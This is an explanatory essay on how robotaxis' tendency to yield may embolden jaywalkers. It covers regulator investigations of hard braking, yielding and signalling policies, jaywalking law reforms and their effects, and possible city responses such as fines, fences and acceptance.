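A driver following a robotaxi one second behind leaves a gap of about 11 meters. That is plenty if the robotaxi stops gently, slightly too short if it stops for someone who steps out 15 meters ahead, and far too short if it makes an emergency stop.

NHTSA has investigated two American robotaxi companies for unexpected braking. It opened the first case, on Cruise, in December 2022 after reports of three rear-end crashes with two injuries (Insurance Journal, 2024). NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the summary that closed the case, counts 7,632 hard-braking events and finds that Cruise's cars contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes caused injuries, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists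 and pedestrians.

These numbers don't measure how often people forced Cruise's cars to stop. Investigators selected events by measures such as deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total includes both necessary and mistaken stops. Cruise described the fault as a rare reaction to vehicles or cyclists that suddenly approached from behind. The software could mispredict their paths, lose precision at close range, or respond wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary but updated the software in its 1,194 vehicles and recalled them in August 2024.

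The second company, Zoox, had four collisions that NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes partly to hard braking by its vehicles. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox described two of them, which happened in April 2024 and involved test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the Zoox and moved across to its other side, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

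Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. It still filed a recall of 258 units in March 2025, after updating the software. According to NHTSA, the older software might brake hard if, for example, a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk.

Regulators also investigate cars that seem too assertive. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the automated-driving company Avride after 16 crashes in Texas. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency said the cars' behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness". A company that makes its cars yield less often to reduce needless braking can therefore still face scrutiny.

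*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study described earlier, found that the rate of police-reportable crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a driverless Waymo was 40% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo rate would probably be higher if jaywalkers were constantly forcing these cars into emergency stops.

But Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, so the share of its crashes in which it was rear-ended was nearly twice that of human drivers. Waymo's stops may surprise the drivers behind, or its software may be better at preventing crashes it would cause than crashes other drivers would cause. The crash rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

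### Real pedestrians and false alarms

A robotaxi may brake hard because someone steps into its path, because it wrongly expects a person nearby to do so, or because of a fault that has nothing to do with people. Only the first cause directly fits the feedback loop between yielding and jaywalking. In Las Vegas, the car braked for an actual bicyclist, but by Zoox's own account it didn't need to brake so hard. The shuttle in Columbus braked in response to its own steering.

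Better prediction can prevent abrupt stops caused by false alarms, at no loss to the passengers. When a jaywalker really does step out 15 meters ahead, better prediction helps only if it lets the car start slowing before she does.

Bolder crossing could also cause more false alarms. If people at the curb step out more often, it makes more sense for the software to brake for anyone standing there, including those who are only waiting for a bus. Passengers would then experience more abrupt stops even when nobody had stepped out, and counting people in the road would not capture this effect of jaywalking.

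No published source appears to report how many of robotaxis' hard stops were for jaywalkers, or whether that number has changed over time. The companies probably have the data to work this out, since Cruise and Zoox could both list their hard-braking events for NHTSA, and the cars' sensors record who was nearby. To measure the effect on passengers, a company would have to sort those events by whether someone had entered the car's path, how far ahead that person was and who had the right of way, then divide the counts by the miles driven with a rider aboard.

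## How a robotaxi's yielding could be designed

A company can reduce its robotaxis' abrupt stops without relaxing the rule against hitting people. "Always yield" combines two rules that people often confuse, a collision rule against hitting anyone in the way and a courtesy rule of giving way to anyone who might step out. A car that follows only the collision rule brakes for a pedestrian in its lane but drives past one standing at the curb, as most human drivers do.

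### Passing someone at the curb

Suppose a car's brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it at 8 meters per second squared. At 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 meters per second, it needs about 13 meters to stop. If someone appears in its lane 10 meters ahead, the car can't stop in time.

But a woman at the curb needs some time, *T*, to walk into the car's path. The car avoids her if it can either pass before she gets there or stop short of her. It can always do one or the other if the distance it covers in *T* seconds is at least its stopping distance:

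*vT* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*

or, more simply,

*T* ≥ *τ* + *v*/2*a*

Here *τ* is the delay before the brakes engage, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 25 miles per hour, *T* must be at least 1.2 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 1.7 meters in that time.

A car can drive past a woman standing at least 1.7 meters from its path at 25 miles per hour without running into her, whenever she sets off. This assumes that she walks and that the software notices her first step at once. If she stands only one meter from its path, the car has to slow to about 8 miles per hour or move over. To pass a child who might run out at 3 meters per second, a car going 25 miles per hour needs to leave 3.6 meters of space.

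On narrow streets, human drivers often leave much less room and rely on people to stay on the sidewalk. A robotaxi that never relied on people to do so would have to drive very slowly past every crowded bus stop. Where there is enough room, though, a robotaxi can relax the courtesy rule and keep the collision rule.

### Stopping, easing off or holding speed

The simplest policy is to yield to everyone and accept the delay. The Italian shuttle described earlier came close to this. People can easily learn what the car will do, and on a quiet street it rarely has to wait long. The main objection is that this policy invites the feedback loop. The car also stops for people who never meant to cross, and every needless stop shows onlookers that it gives way.

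A car could instead slow a little whenever someone might step out, and brake fully only if they do. This would suit passengers, who found early braking much less aggressive in the Alcalá experiment. But slowing also suggests that the car will stop, so it may encourage people to cross. Still, people who respond to an early signal tend to step out while the car is far away and can stop easily.

A more assertive car would hold its speed when it has the right of way and enough room to brake, and move off promptly once people have passed. Waymo's recent changes seem to include the latter. An assertive car wouldn't lose time slowing for people who are only standing by the road. But if its software wrongly predicts that someone will stay put, the car has to brake from full speed. At a crosswalk where pedestrians have the right of way, holding speed may also be illegal and could teach them to step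 out to make the car stop. A company could reduce these problems by using this policy only between crosswalks and where people stand well back from the lane.

Suppose a woman is standing at the curb in the middle of a block, 30 meters ahead of a robotaxi traveling at 25 miles per hour. The car can brake to a stop beside her, slow down gently at 1 meter per second squared, or hold its speed. If it stops, it waits five seconds before leaving. After stopping or slowing down, it speeds up again at 1.5 meters per second squared.

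| | Stop for her | Ease off | Hold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if she never crosses | 11 s | 0.7 s | None |
| Speed when the car is 15 m away | 18 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| Braking needed if she steps out at that point | 2.1 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |

If the pedestrian steps out immediately, the car needs to brake at 2.1 meters per second squared under all three policies. The policies differ when she steps out late. Easing off delays the car by 0.7 seconds, but it reduces the braking she can force at 15 meters by about a quarter, and the brakes are already engaged when she steps out.

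But easing off is less useful if it encourages people to cross. If it leads one additional person in ten to step out, the extra stops delay passengers by an average of about a second per encounter, which is more than the delay from the slowing itself.

None of the three policies deters pedestrians who know the car will brake once they are in the road. Holding speed mainly prevents needless stops for people who are undecided or not crossing. It may also slow the spread of bold crossing, since onlookers see robotaxis give way less often.

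### Discomfort as a deterrent

In Camara and Fox's Sequential Chicken model, the car deters pedestrians with a small risk of a collision. Camara and Fox reject this as unethical and note that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. The model also works if the car imposes a milder penalty more often. They mention spraying water at people who block the car or embarrassing them with a horn, but the option they explore is having the car come uncomfortably close to pedestrians.

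The idea draws on Edward Hall's 1966 theory of personal space, which divides the area around a person into four zones:

| Zone | Distance from the person |
|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m |
| Public | Beyond 3.6 m |

Camara and Fox connect these zones to physical danger. They define a trust zone, a range of distances at which a pedestrian in the car's path can't get clear in time but the car can still stop. She has to trust it to do so. If the car is any closer, neither of them can prevent a collision. If it is farther away, she can get clear without its help. The two edges of the zone are

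near edge = *vt*<sub>car</sub> + *v*²/2*μg*

far edge = *vt*<sub>ped</sub> + *wv*/*u*

Here *t*<sub>car</sub> and *t*<sub>ped</sub> are the reaction times of the car and the pedestrian, *μ* is the friction between tires and road, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *w* is the car's width and *u* is the pedestrian's walking speed.

For a car at 25 miles per hour on a dry road, the zone runs from about 13 to 27 meters. This assumes that the car reacts in half a second and the pedestrian in one second, the car is 2 meters wide, and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 meters per second. The woman 30 meters away is just outside the zone, so she could cross the width of the car before it arrived, even if it never slowed.

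When Camara and Fox set the vehicle's speed to a walking pace of 1.1 meters per second, the zone was only a few meters wide and matched Hall's social zone to within 4%. People may therefore dislike closeness partly because it makes them depend on someone else's decision. The match is only suggestive, because it depends on the reaction times and braking that the model assumes.

A car at walking pace can inch toward people who are blocking it without throwing its passengers forward. At 25 miles per hour, it would have to continue well into the trust zone before braking, and its passengers would suffer the kind of stop the policy was meant to prevent. It also couldn't safely aim to stop a meter away from a pedestrian, because stopping from that speed at 4 meters per second squared takes about 16 meters, and brakes 10% weaker than expected would add another 1.7 meters.

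The discomfort of being close to a car may also be too weak to deter people. Soni and Fox's trial may suggest that it bothers people only as much as losing 3 seconds. If so, someone who would save 10 seconds by crossing will put up with it every time.

A consultation described by the Scottish Law Commission asked whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that a person who did not move would face some chance of injury. Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 were strongly opposed. About 30 argued in favor, mostly for limited circumstances or with safeguards. Respondents chose to take part, so these numbers don't measure public opinion.

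Fox himself supported edging forward most strongly, arguing that a vehicle needs a credible threat to make any progress. Wayve, a driving software company, thought edging through would probably be necessary in most city centers. Another respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately allowing contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging only when the pedestrians were already moving. That seems a sensible limit, because a person standing still in front of the car may be unable to move.

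### Lights, horns and voice messages

External displays can encourage or discourage crossing, depending on the message. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), clear signs that the car was yielding, such as moving pedestrian icons, sped up crossing decisions. But in the French survey by Bonneviot and colleagues, displays also made respondents more willing to cross the road away from a crossing. A company worried about jaywalking may discourage it better by signaling that the car is about to leave.

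Chen and colleagues tested such a signal on their closed track. Ten seconds after the car stopped at a crosswalk, it used its lights to warn that it would set off in another 10. Without the warning, the 14 participants were willing to cross until an average of 18.8 seconds after the car stopped, just before it moved again. With the warning, they were willing to cross until 14.8 seconds when the lights turned steady amber and 15.8 seconds when they blinked. A robotaxi facing a steady stream of pedestrians might use a similar signal to get a gap a few seconds sooner.

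While the car was still approaching, its lights made no significant difference. Participants made their decisions at an average distance of 31 to 34 meters, whatever the lights showed. The lights therefore seem more useful for ending a wait than for preventing someone from stepping out.

Participants did not cross, and the car left when it was supposed to. But a robotaxi that follows the collision rule would have to stay if someone ignored the warning. If enough people learned this, the signal would stop being effective.

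People also have to notice the signal and understand it. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a hidden driver drove the car along a university road. Only 45 of the 166 people who crossed its path, or 27%, looked directly at it. Many followed others who were already crossing. Of the eight people who filled in a questionnaire after meeting the car with its lights on, four remembered the lights, but none of those four knew how to respond to them.

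A horn or a spoken warning can reach people who aren't looking. In the UK consultation, the law firm Weightmans proposed that a vehicle with no one in charge should give an audible warning and start recording before it edged forward. Sound would also restore some of the embarrassment that jaywalkers feel when they hold up human drivers. But it disturbs everyone nearby and can't warn a deaf pedestrian. A company could limit the disturbance by using sound only when its car has been stuck for some time.

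### Cars that are hard to recognize

A company could also try to keep people from recognizing its robotaxis. In 2016, Volvo Cars announced plans for a London trial in which families would use up to 100 automated cars on public roads in 2018. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at the company, said the first cars would look like any other Volvo. Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars* quotes his reason: "I'm pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked".

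Volvo planned to leave its driverless cars unmarked so that people would not bully them. It was worried mainly about drivers who might brake hard in front of the cars. Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016) cites a London School of Economics survey of nearly 12,000 European drivers, which found that aggressive drivers would try to take advantage of driverless cars. By January 2018, Volvo had cut back and delayed a related trial in Gothenburg, according to ETSC's *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (2018). No published results appear to show whether people treated unmarked cars better.

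A robotaxi is harder to disguise than Volvo's test cars, which had someone in the driver's seat, because people can recognize it by its empty seat and the sensors covering its roof. But recognizing a robotaxi may not make people bolder until they have learned to expect it to stop. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* found that roof sensors and text identifying the car as automated drew people's eyes but did not significantly change their crossing decisions.

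Disguising a robotaxi also withholds information people may want for their own safety. The UK consultation cites a principle that an automated system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Driverless Futures, a research project that raised the issue, also noted that some developers take the opposing view that labels change people's behavior and stop the cars from working properly.

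Regulators are moving toward labeling automated vehicles with lamps. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft United Nations specification from June, would require turquoise lamps on the front and rear of these vehicles. The lamps would come on only when the vehicle was driving itself, and nobody could switch them by hand. At a UN session in October 2025, experts from France and Japan supported making the lamps visible from every direction, including to pedestrians, according to TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025). GTB's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026) still lists the lamps on the agenda for a meeting on November 26, 2026. Mercedes already uses turquoise to show when its automated driving feature is on, Stanford CIS reports.

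Turquoise lamps meant only to show that no human is driving could also encourage people to cross. When Chen and colleagues showed 17 people various lights without explaining them, most took steady turquoise as a sign that they could cross. Some said the color seemed calm. If pedestrians on real streets react the same way, the lamps could lead them to step out in front of a car that is not yielding.

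### Planning around people's reactions

To choose between these policies at each encounter, the car has to predict what the pedestrian will do. A simple planner predicts her path and plans the car's motion around it. An interaction-aware planner also predicts how she will respond to the car, since she may cross if it slows and wait if it keeps its speed.

Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, use a simple model of this response. It starts with the time margin *m*, which is how many seconds later the car would reach the crossing point than the pedestrian would. The chance that she crosses is

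1 / (1 + exp(*c* − *m*))

where a higher *c* describes a more cautious person. If *c* is 2, she has a 12% chance of crossing when she and the car would arrive together and a 50% chance when she would arrive two seconds earlier.

The planner predicts how the pedestrian would move under each acceleration the car could choose over the next few moments. It then picks the one with the lowest total penalty for harsh acceleration or braking, departing from the desired speed, and getting close to her. If she stands still, the planner gradually lowers its estimate of how much she wants to cross, so that she and the car don't wait for each other indefinitely.

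Varga and colleagues compared this planner with two others in a simulator, where 25 people walked toward a street projected on a wall. A cautious planner stopped for anyone near the road and waited for a set time. A simple rule-based planner yielded if the person seemed to want to cross. Participants used a joystick to show how strongly they wanted to cross. In the encounters the researchers measured, participants hesitated at the roadside and then either crossed or let the car go.

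| | Cautious | Rule-based | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration when the person crossed first | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Average duration when the car went first | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Taking people's intentions into account saved more than 12 seconds when the car went first. Most participants preferred it, so pedestrians don't necessarily want a car that always defers to them. But the complex planner did no better than the simple rules. When people crossed first, it saved only a second on average compared with the cautious planner. In some very long encounters, people hesitated partway across and the car kept adjusting its speed.

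The two planners that considered intentions also left smaller safety margins. The average time to collision fell from about 42 seconds to about 8. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the formula divides by the car's speed and gives very large values when the car has almost stopped. Still, some participants who preferred the cautious car felt it was safer.

The joystick gave the software a clear signal, but on a real street a car has to infer people's intentions from how they stand, look and move. Once people know which movements make the car yield, they can exaggerate them, for example by leaning forward or putting a foot in the road. An interaction-aware car could therefore be easier to manipulate than one that responds only to people in its lane.

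The planner's predictions can also become wrong if pedestrians' behavior changes. Suppose a company sets *c* at 2 because that fits pedestrians today. If familiarity with robotaxis lowers the true value to 0, half of the people who would reach the crossing point at the same time as the car will cross. The software will still predict that only about one in eight will, so it will have to brake late for many of the additional people who cross.

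A simulation shows how much the choice of model pedestrian affects braking. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, adjusted the distance at which a simulated car begins an emergency stop. They tuned one version on close calls with humanlike pedestrians and another on exaggerated jaywalkers, who might dash out, freeze or turn back. They then tested both versions, along with the original car, on the same 100 humanlike pedestrians:

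| | Encounters with braking above 2.5 m/s² | Average delay | Narrowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 83% | 0.12 s | 1.05 s |
| Tuned on humanlike pedestrians | 17% | 0.05 s | 1.80 s |
| Tuned on jaywalkers | 38% | 0.25 s | 1.62 s |

The car tuned on jaywalkers braked hard more than twice as often as the one tuned on humanlike pedestrians and lost five times as much time, though the delays were tiny. Wang and colleagues conclude that preparing for unrealistically bold people makes a car too cautious. Averages are a poor guide to safety, however. Before tuning, the margin, which is the time between one party passing the crossing point and the other reaching it, fell below 1.5 seconds for only eight of the 100 simulated people, and not every time even for them.

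The humanlike pedestrian model reproduces how people behaved around human drivers in an earlier simulator study. If robotaxis make people bolder, the exaggerated jaywalkers may become more realistic. Wang and colleagues did not report how the car tuned on humanlike pedestrians would handle exaggerated jaywalkers, which is the most important test for the feedback loop.

A company can keep updating its model with new recordings, but its cars influence the behavior they record. Cautious cars may make pedestrians bolder, and data on bolder pedestrians would then justify even more caution. To detect this, the company could vary its cars' driving style slightly between similar neighborhoods and compare how pedestrians' crossing behavior changes in each.

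### People who cannot read an assertive car

A car that holds its speed relies on the pedestrian to notice, understand and wait. A blind person can't see that it isn't slowing, and a young child may not realize what that means. Older people may also misjudge it. In the UK consultation, Fox mentioned early signs that they may be more assertive than younger pedestrians because they expect drivers to give way.

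Some people also need more time to get out of a car's way. At 25 miles per hour, the trust zone extends to about 39 meters ahead of the car for someone who walks at 0.8 meters per second, compared with 27 meters for a brisk walker. If both step out 30 meters ahead of the car, the brisk walker can cross before it arrives, but the slower one needs it to brake. Inching forward is especially risky around people who can't move aside quickly. The charity DeafblindUK told the consultation that inching forward would be acceptable only if sensors could stop the vehicle before it touched anyone.

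A car could give extra room to anyone it identifies as a child, an older person or a wheelchair user. This would treat people differently by age or disability, which some respondents opposed. Five AI, a driving-software company, saw no problem with differences between groups as long as everyone received a minimum level of safety. Extra caution seems easier to defend than extra assertiveness, but it fails when the software doesn't recognize a disability, and many are invisible.

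Varga and colleagues recommend that cars drive cautiously whenever they are unsure what a person intends. This would protect many vulnerable people without the car having to classify them as vulnerable. Some bold adults would get the same treatment by behaving unpredictably, and the added caution would delay passengers.

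## Laws, streets and customs, and whether more jaywalking is a problem

A pedestrian who makes a robotaxi stop saves time but delays other people, and sometimes the pedestrian saves more time than they lose. The woman in the opening example crosses mid-block to save a minute. A gentle stop with a five-second wait delays the car by about 11.5 seconds. If the car has one passenger, she saves about five times as much time as the passenger loses. But if six people are sitting in the robotaxi and the cars stuck behind it, they lose a total of 69 seconds, and 40 people on a bus would lose a total of nearly eight minutes. If crossing mid-block saves her only 10 seconds, even a single passenger loses more time than she saves.

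People on foot could gain more than time. Millard-Ball told Maclean's that parents might let children play on residential streets if the cars there always stopped, and that cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane instead of the gutter. Changing Lanes counters with a list of those who could be delayed: parents late for daycare pickup, workers trying to make a shift, delivery companies and ambulances. American cities faced a similar conflict a century ago and mostly decided it in favor of cars.

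### How jaywalking became an offense

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how Americans came to think of streets as places for cars. In 1910, people walked, sold goods and played in the road, and most would have agreed that it was no place for fast driving. Judges usually defended the right to cross anywhere, and cities that tried to confine pedestrians to crosswalks nearly always failed.

As cars killed more people, many residents wanted to slow the cars down. In 1923, more than 10% of Cincinnati's population signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles per hour. The local car industry paid for a large campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly. According to Norton, the industry learned from the scare that it had to change people's minds about who belonged in the street.

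The word "jaywalker" helped because it was an insult. A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too unsophisticated to walk properly in a city. Safety campaigns, often backed by car clubs and dealers, spread the word. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who cut corners, and at a parade in New York a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

Los Angeles combined ridicule with law. Its traffic ordinance of January 1925 required downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. At first, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and embarrassed people hurried back to the curb in front of an amused crowd. Other cities copied the ordinance.

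It also gave pedestrians the right to stop cars at crossings without signals by raising a hand. The Los Angeles Times reported that pedestrians didn't use this right, because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop. A robotaxi that reliably yields would give people a reason to use such rights.

### How four places relaxed their laws

Several states and cities have loosened their jaywalking laws since 2021, mainly because of how police enforced them. *Crossing against the light?* (Marcelo, 2024) cites the sponsor of New York City's jaywalking bill as saying that Black and Latino people received more than 90% of the jaywalking tickets issued there in 2023. In Denver, Black residents make up about 10% of the population but received 41% of the 135 jaywalking citations that a council member's office found for 2017 to 2022, according to Westword's *Denver City Council Votes to Decriminalize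 Jaywalking*.

Kendra Black, who voted against Denver's change, told the Denver Gazette (2023) that an average of 22 citations a year could not show that police were targeting anyone. But 10% of the 135 citations would be about 14, and Black residents received about 55, a gap too large to be chance. The gap doesn't prove that officers were biased, because people may jaywalk more where crosswalks are scarce. In *Jaywalking in California*, Santos, Lutzker and Griswold (2026) found similar disparities in police stops and think that wide roads with few crosswalks, especially in neglected neighborhoods, probably contribute.

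The new laws differ in how much they allow:

| | In force | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | March 2021 | Police may not stop anyone for crossing improperly | Pedestrians must use intersections or marked crosswalks where possible |
| California | January 2023 | Police may stop a pedestrian only if a careful person would see an immediate danger of collision | The crossing rules themselves |
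| Denver | Early 2023 | People may cross mid-block unless there are traffic lights at both ends of the block | Pedestrians must yield outside crosswalks |
| New York City | February 2025 | People may cross against the signal or mid-block, except on limited-access highways | They do not have the right of way when they do |

Virginia still has a rule on where pedestrians must cross, set out in the Code of Virginia's *How and where pedestrians to cross highways*, and the San Diego Police Department reminded its officers that California's law "does not legalize" jaywalking. New York City legalized it in 2024 through the City Council's *Local Law No. 98*. Pedestrians there are supposed to yield to traffic that has the right of way, but failing to do so is not a violation. Much of the bolder crossing that robotaxis might encourage in New York would therefore not legally be jaywalking.

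New York's law would also require a robotaxi, like any other vehicle, to yield to someone finishing a crossing in a crosswalk while the hand signal flashes. Mid-block, the robotaxi would have the right of way over pedestrians but would still have to take due care.

### Deaths after the laws changed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier version of the state's law in 2021 because he feared it would encourage unsafe crossing. KPBS (2021) reported that the state's sheriffs had argued the bill would confuse drivers and pedestrians about what to expect of each other.

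Early figures did not support this. Schmitt (2022), in *These Communities Are Making Progress After ‘Jaywalking’ Reform*, found that pedestrian deaths and injuries in Virginia were typical in 2021. In Nevada, which had reduced jaywalking from a misdemeanor to a $100 civil fine that June, pedestrian deaths rose from 82 to 85. These figures cover a year or less after the reforms, which is too short to show much, and Schmitt wrote the article for America Walks, a group that campaigns for such reforms.

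Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, give figures for a longer period. The table compares average deaths per year before and after each change, leaving out 2021 for Virginia and Nevada because their laws changed partway through it:

| | Before | After | Change | National change over the same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 119 | 142 | +20% | +11% |
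| Nevada | 76 | 106 | +41% | +11% |
| California | 1,094 | 998 | −9% | +1% |

Virginia's extra increase is small enough to be chance. Nevada's is probably too large to be chance, but the law is not an obvious cause. Nevada had 89 deaths in 2022, the first full year under the new law, and deaths rose to 110 the next year. If weaker enforcement were the cause, Virginia should have had the larger increase, because its law went further and banned police stops altogether.

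California's decline is also weak evidence that the change made streets safer. The state averaged 1,083 deaths a year in 2023 and 2024, almost the same as before, and deaths then fell to a preliminary 828 in 2025. The California Highway Patrol must report on the law's effects by January 1, 2028, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

Total traffic deaths in New York City fell from 253 in 2024 to 205 in 2025, the lowest on record, according to NYC DOT's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026). Pedestrian deaths kept falling, from 53 in the first half of 2025 to 46 in the first half of 2026, amNewYork's *Vision Zero* (2026) reports. But experts credited the city's new charge for driving into its center, while the city credited its redesigned streets, according to CBS News' *As NYC traffic deaths hit record low* (2025).

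These figures suggest that jaywalking laws made little difference to safety, at least as police enforced them. Wyatt Gordon, a Virginia reporter interviewed by Schmitt, thought that few Virginians knew about the change and that the fear of being killed deters people far more than a fine. If so, we can learn little about robotaxis from these results, because relaxing a law removes only the fine, whereas a car that always yields removes most of the danger.

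### Possible futures and possible responses

Scientific American summarizes three ways that Millard-Ball said cities could develop once cars drive themselves. In the first, people cross wherever they like, cars drop their passengers at the edge of the city center, and walking becomes the fastest way to get around. In the second, governments protect the flow of traffic with fences, stricter enforcement and rules that make jaywalkers liable for collisions. In the third, people keep driving themselves because trips in self-driving cars take too long.

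The third future depends on pedestrians still being afraid of human drivers. A reader commenting on the Changing Lanes essay points out that ordinary new cars will also get systems that brake for pedestrians, which would make their drivers less of a threat. The delay would also have to be long, since many passengers might accept an extra two minutes from ten gentle stops in exchange for time to read or work.

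Changing Lanes considers four responses to people who exploit robotaxis. Acceptance leads to Millard-Ball's first future, while authority (automatic fines) and separation (fences and dedicated lanes) lead to the second. Its preferred response is the fourth, culture, in which people come to see holding up a robotaxi as rude, much as they came to see smoking in restaurants. The car could sound an alarm, or a remote operator could scold the offender over a loudspeaker.

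Norton's history offers some support for the cultural response, since ridicule changed behavior in Los Angeles when rules alone had not. But the people who jeered at jaywalkers in the 1920s had help from the police, a wealthy industry and cars that might run pedestrians over. Robotaxi companies would be asking for courtesy without that threat. They would also have trouble shaming people for legal crossings, and people would be right to complain about an alarm that went off at someone in a crosswalk.

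Physically separating pedestrians from traffic would work even for people who don't care about manners, and it would keep them away from human drivers too. The essay describes a possible layout in which main roads are reserved for automated vehicles, pedestrians cross them only at set points, and everyone mixes on the slow streets in between. It concludes that building this in existing cities would take too long.

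Fences also slow pedestrians down. If the nearest crosswalk is 100 meters away, a person going to the building opposite has to walk 200 meters farther, which takes about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. That is as much time as 12 people in cars would lose in total if they stopped for her. A fence may be worth it on a main road full of buses, but on a side street it would probably waste more time than it saved.

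Cities can change their streets more easily than how robotaxis operate. State laws often determine what local governments may regulate. Josh Naramore of the National Association of City Transportation Officials told Planning Magazine that city officials have "few — if any — tools" to align robotaxi companies' operations with city goals.

### Whether acceptance would bring a city to a standstill

Changing Lanes predicts that if a city accepts pedestrians crossing more boldly, its traffic will eventually come to a standstill. Millard-Ball likewise imagined a gridlocked Manhattan in 2050. Neither gives measurements, but a standard formula for the capacity of a road without signals can roughly estimate when this would happen.

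As in the earlier waiting-time formula, *r* is the average number of people who step out per second and *g* is the clear gap in seconds that a car needs. If each car waiting behind the first needs another *h* seconds, the number of cars that can pass per second is

*r* exp(−*rg*) / (1 − exp(−*rh*))

With a five-second gap for the first car and two more seconds for each car that follows, the lane can carry:

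| One person steps out every | Cars per hour |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1,570 |
| 10 seconds | 1,200 |
| 3 seconds | 470 |
| 1 second | 30 |

At the same spacing between cars, a traffic light that is green half the time lets through about 900 cars an hour. Pedestrians would have to step out about once every six seconds to hold up traffic more than the light does. Few residential streets are that busy with pedestrians, but many downtown blocks are at lunchtime.

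The calculation covers only one crossing point. On a long block, a car might have to stop several times, and a line of waiting cars could stretch back into an intersection and block the cross street. A few crowded places could delay traffic across a much larger area. A city could prevent some of this by closing those blocks to cars or putting fences along them.

Congestion would also limit itself to some extent. The essay predicts that travelers in a hurry will abandon robotaxis, and Millard-Ball expects some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Both changes would leave fewer cars to get stuck. Buses are a harder problem, because they carry many people and can't easily avoid the crowded streets. The essay's section on separation undercuts its prediction, because it says slow zones surrounded by faster main roads are compatible with good transport across a city, and cites Barcelona as an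 example. Acceptance could work similarly if a city limited it to the streets inside such zones.

If traffic slows down in a city with robotaxis, the cause may be the cars themselves rather than pedestrians. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* quotes a San Francisco report that attributes about half of the city's increase in congestion from 2010 to 2016 to ride-hailing and warns that automated services may add to congestion. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, proposes regulating the congestion that robotaxis cause, which would help with the extra traffic but not with jaywalking.

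### Fines from the cars' own cameras

Fines could matter more once danger no longer deters people from jaywalking. Suppose a pedestrian values her time at $20 an hour, so saving 10 seconds is worth about 5.6 cents. A $100 fine would deter her if her chance of being fined were above one in 1,800. Enforcement in Denver was much weaker. Even if people there crossed illegally only a million times a year, 22 citations would mean a chance of about one in 45,000.

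Robotaxis could make fines far more likely, because their cameras already record everyone who steps in front of them. Changing Lanes describes a system in which facial recognition software would identify offenders and send them tickets. According to the essay, the idea has some merit, but no Western city will adopt it. The public would have to accept constant surveillance, the software would have to be much better, and robotaxi companies would not want to provoke the people whose tolerance they depend on.

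Everyone would lose some privacy, since a system that can identify a jaywalker must be able to identify any passerby. A wrong match would send a fine to someone who was never there. With cameras, individual officers would at least no longer decide whom to stop, but most tickets could still be issued in neighborhoods with many robotaxis and few crosswalks.

Police could also fine fewer jaywalkers under the newer laws. In New York, stepping in front of a robotaxi mid-block is no longer a violation. In California, police may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only when a careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. A jaywalker could argue that there was no such danger because the robotaxi was certain to stop, and that argument would get stronger as the cars yield more reliably.

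Deliberate obstruction is a better target for enforcement than jaywalking. Someone who stands in front of a robotaxi to trap its passenger isn't saving time, as a jaywalker is, and police can respond to the passenger's call without monitoring everyone else. The car can do little by itself, given the opposition in the UK consultation to letting cars edge through people.

### Stepping out in front of human drivers

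The most serious objection to bolder crossing is the danger to pedestrians. Those who get used to cars that stop may step out in front of a human driver who doesn't, either because they mistake the car for a robotaxi or have stopped checking.

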